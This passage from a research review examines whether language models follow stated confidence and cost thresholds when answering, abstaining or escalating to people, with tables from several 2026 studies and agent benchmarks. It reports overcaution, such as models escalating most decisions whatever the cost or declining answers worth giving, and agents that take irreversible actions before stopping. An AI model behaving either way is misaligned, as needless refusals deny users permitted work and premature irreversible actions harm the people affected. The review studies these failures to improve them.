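| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 0.47 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 0.58 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.50 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | 0.82 | −0.79 | −0.37 |
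| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 0.73 | −0.78 | −0.46 |

The difference between the fourth and fifth columns is the loss from not acting on stated confidence, and the remaining shortfall below zero is the loss from overconfidence. Failure to act on stated confidence accounts for nearly all of GPT-5-nano's loss, and overconfidence accounts for more than half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. None of the ten models scored above zero even with the program, so a user who cared this much about errors would have done at least as well by declining every question.

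The calibration errors on this exam, between 0.47 and 0.85, suggest that many of the models estimated their own uncertainty poorly, whereas Wang and colleagues emphasise that models "know" they are uncertain and fail to act on it.

They also report how often each model's decision matched the best decision given its own stated confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest share, at 62%, and GPT-5-nano had one of the lower shares, at 19%. But a model that always answered and claimed to be certain would score 100% on this measure. High consistency can therefore be a sign of overconfidence, and is useful only if the confidence is accurate.

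A model's stated confidence may also differ from whatever internal estimate guides its choice. If so, the model could be acting sensibly on an estimate that it reports inaccurately. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving the model the probability.

### Naming the option matters more than naming the price

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, ran this test and several others in November. To follow a stated threshold, a model must be allowed to decline, have a usable estimate of the relevant probability, and compare that estimate with the threshold. A prompt that mentions declining meets only the first condition, but it can make a model decline far more often and so appear to follow the threshold.

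The main tests used twelve versions of four small open models, OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, each with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Moon gave them short factual questions with different wordings of the rule. These are the average shares of questions declined at a threshold of 0.75:

| Wording of the prompt | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| The rule from the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues | 20% |
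| The same rule, plus a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" | 91% |
| The rule as points lost for errors | 24% |
| Two paraphrases of the rule | 35% and 10% |
| The rule, plus a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |

The threshold itself had little effect. When it rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of cases in which the models declined fell by 0.8 percentage points with the "I abstain" line in place and by 5.5 points without it, when it should have risen or stayed the same. These models responded less to the threshold than the four larger ones in the February tests, all of which declined more often as it rose.

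Models also made inconsistent decisions on the same question. If a model's confidence in an answer stays the same, it shouldn't decline at a threshold of 0.5 and then answer at 0.9. Without the "I abstain" line, models broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and one model broke it on 40%. Random variation, or a change in the model's confidence when it reads a new threshold, could explain some of these reversals.

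Reversals were much rarer with the line in place. A model that believed nearly every answer had less than a 50% chance of being right would be following the rule if it declined almost everything at all three thresholds. Its beliefs would be too pessimistic, though, because a recalibrated confidence score selected 46% of the questions at t = 0.5, and the models answered 71% of those correctly.

To remove the effect of calibration, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. At a stated probability of 0.7, for example, the model should answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the twelve versions averaged 0.037. The average rose to 0.182 when the prompt gave only the numbers, without the question or answer. Some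 models therefore seem to have judged the answer for themselves despite the stated probability, so the low first score is not entirely due to a failure to compare two numbers.

Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better on this test, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. Yet when they judged their own answers with the "I abstain" line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share they declined by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points. They could apply a threshold to a probability they were given, but they seemed not to apply one to their own probability estimates.

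### A threshold outside the model

A program can apply the threshold instead of the model, as in the January tests. Moon asked each model whether its answer was true and used labelled answers to calibrate the probability the model gave to "true". Moon then released the answer only if the calibrated probability exceeded the threshold.

| Threshold | Answered when the model decides | Share of those right | Answered when the program decides | Share of those right |
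|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The "model decides" columns are for the prompt with the "I abstain" line. At t = 0.5, the models withheld many answers worth giving, and the program scored clearly higher. At 0.75, the difference was too small to be sure of. At 0.9, both scored close to what declining every question would score.

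The program guarantees that the share of questions answered never rises with the threshold, but its estimates can still be poor. When Moon calibrated it on trivia questions and applied it to PopQA, a collection that includes many obscure facts, it answered 29% of them at t = 0.75 and scored worse than if it had declined every question. Calibrating it on PopQA and applying it to trivia made it too cautious. Applying the threshold outside the model therefore fixes the model's failure to follow it, but this approach still needs labelled examples that resemble the cases in use, which are scarce for a novel state.

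### What is known about newer models

Results from the small open models don't show how larger ones behave. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (March 2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B uses its confidence when deciding whether to answer. With no threshold in the prompt, it declined about half the time when its confidence was 39%, and less often when its confidence was higher. With a stated threshold, it declined more often as the threshold rose, but it gave its own confidence too little weight, so each 10-point rise in the threshold needed about 15 more points of confidence to offset it. Moon adds that GPT-4o, in the same study, declined 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, where it should have answered unless it was almost certain to be wrong.

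In a pilot test for *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the most recent model in these studies, had to choose which of several statements of law fitted a court case. When none of the statements was correct, it still chose one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. The prompt set no penalty for errors, so the result shows poor calibration but is little evidence of whether the model would follow a cost-based threshold. A program that rejected answers with less than 90% confidence removed many of the wrong choices, but the researchers needed questions with known answers to find that cut-off.

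These results suggest that larger models respond to stated costs more than the small ones in Moon's study, though not reliably, and that their confidence can still be badly wrong. Several capable models in the January tests barely responded to the costs. Users should therefore test the particular model and wording before relying on either.

### When to act and when to escalate

Agents face the same choice when they can act on a decision or pass it to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, let c_ℓ be the cost of the person's time and c_w the cost of a wrong action. If a correct decision costs nothing and the agent has a probability p of being right, Chow's rule is to act when

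p > 1 − c_ℓ/c_w.

If a wrong action costs four times as much as a person's time, the threshold is 75%. The formula assumes that the person is always right.

In tests published in April 2026, eight models made predictions about hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences, using records of real human decisions. Each prompt included a simple rule and its accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had their loans approved. After making a prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

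The prompts in this first test included no information about costs, so these thresholds are the models' defaults. Rearranging the formula to c_w/c_ℓ = 1/(1 − p) gives the cost ratio that each default implies.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied cost of an error, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
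| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano to save money would raise the implied cost of an error about fivefold, even with the same prompt. If the straight line fitted to the last two models' results holds up to perfect accuracy, they would still escalate more than half their decisions at that point, so no cost of error could justify their behaviour. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold.

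The models' estimates of their own accuracy were also poor. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred these estimates by removing the accuracy figure from the prompt, recording how often each model escalated, and finding the stated accuracy that produced the same escalation rate. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on some loan decisions and 27 points too high on some comments.

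Overconfidence was not associated with acting more readily. Mixtral 8x7B estimated its own accuracy at 97%, the highest of any model, but escalated most decisions. A designer who measured only calibration would have expected it to act on most of them.

### Changing the threshold a model uses

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two of the models that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating. They also let the models reason longer before deciding. The table shows the share of decisions that matched the 75% threshold, given the accuracy stated in the prompt.

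| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither change helped much alone, but together they added almost 17 points. Giving a model the costs helps little if it doesn't work out what they imply, and reasoning about the prediction tends to make a model more likely to act. GPT-5-mini made some use of the costs even with minimal reasoning. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition instead of 250, so small differences between them are unreliable.

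Training worked better than prompting. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with 1. At 91% accuracy, a cost ratio of 4 gives 0.36, so the model should act, while a ratio of 20 gives 1.8, so it should escalate. The trained model made only one mistake in the test, at a point where the two costs were equal. It was just as accurate on film preferences, which it had not seen in training.

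This shows that a model can learn to follow a threshold when it is given the probability. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84%, because the model made up a figure and used it in otherwise correct arithmetic. The training had taught the model to follow the threshold but had not fixed its calibration.

### Training for any requested threshold

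A more ambitious aim is a model that estimates its own chance of success and follows whatever threshold the user requests. Earlier researchers tried to train such a model by reinforcement learning, varying the target p between questions and using the scoring rule as the reward, but the resulting model behaved almost identically at every target.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced this failure to the training algorithm. It samples several replies to each question, subtracts their average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the replies are wrong and half decline to answer. Declining earns 0, while a wrong answer earns −1 with a confidence target of 0.5 and −9 with a target of 0.9. After the subtraction and division, the rewards become −1 and +1 in both cases, so the training signal no longer reflects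 the size of the penalty. It does so only when the replies to one question include right answers, errors and refusals, which was rare.

Without the division, the adjusted rewards are −0.5 and +0.5 in the first case and −4.5 and +4.5 in the second, so the model can learn the difference. But questions with high targets then dominate training and make it unstable. He and colleagues therefore multiply all the rewards for a question by (1 − p)^b and raise b gradually from 0 to 1. This does not change which choice is best, because every reward for the question is multiplied by the same positive number.

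In October 2026 tests, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters declined about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and 49% at a target of 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Restoring the division made the differences between targets disappear again, which is good evidence for the proposed explanation.

The model now followed the threshold, but its accuracy of 81% was still below 90%. A calibrated model that answered only when it was at least 90% sure would be right more than 90% of the time. The shortfall was small in mathematics and large for obscure facts. On a version of SimpleQA, accuracy averaged 38 percentage points below the target, compared with 39 for a model trained only to be right. The new model scored better than that model because it declined more questions, but it would have scored better still by declining them all. A 30-billion-parameter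 model had nearly the same shortfall on those questions.

Moon's attempt to train OLMo 3 shows that such learning can be fragile. After training at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Training at four thresholds corrected this, so that the model answered more questions at lower thresholds. But adding one sentence asking for short replies made either version answer about 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, even though the threshold was still in the prompt.

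Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared training the model with training a separate selector that decides whether to release its answers. They tested Qwen3-14B at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which they had used in training the model. Compared with a calibrated filter based on the original model's own judgement of its answers, the selector raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%.

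Terven and colleagues' reinforcement learning produced no consistent gains. This is compatible with He and colleagues' results, because Terven and colleagues trained on 504 questions instead of 30,000 and used the equivalent of b = 1 throughout, a setting at which He and colleagues' model also failed to tell the targets apart. On a second set of questions, taken from Google searches, the selector beat the filter but scored lower than declining every question would have. As with Moon's program, what the selector had learned about one kind of question did not carry over well to another.

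### Agents that use tools

A model that declines to answer a question leaves the user without an answer, but an agent that sends messages, changes files or makes payments can do harm before it declines. The right time for an agent to stop may also be partway through a task.

Telling agents to stop when in doubt makes them safer. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, from October 2025, tested twelve models with and without an instruction to quit tasks that seemed unsafe. On a scale from 0 to 3, the instruction raised their average safety rating by 0.40 and lowered their average helpfulness rating by 0.03. By these averages, the instruction is worthwhile unless one point of helpfulness is worth more than about 13 points of safety.

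That is a good result for a few lines of text. But an average rating can't show whether the agents quit at the right threshold, because many slight improvements can raise it as much as one avoided disaster. Like Moon's "I abstain" line, the instruction makes stopping an explicit option, so the agents might quit just as often if the user told them a mistake would be trivial.

AgentAbstain, a benchmark from July 2026, tests whether agents stop when they should. It has 263 pairs of tasks, and in each pair the agent should carry out one task and decline the other. An agent that always acts, or always declines, gets half the tasks right but none of the pairs. The best of 17 models got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. If its mistakes were independent and equally common on both kinds of task, it would have been right on about 77% of each kind. The pair score doesn't separate needless refusals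 from cases where the agent acted but should have declined, so a user who considers the second error far worse would need the two rates separately.

Some of the agents declined only after taking an irreversible action. This combines the harm of a miss with the lost work of a halt. A test based only on the agent's final message would count it as a justified halt, so evaluators have to check the agent's actions too. Designers should also put the threshold before each action that the agent can't undo, where a separate check can still block it, as the classifier in Claude Code does.
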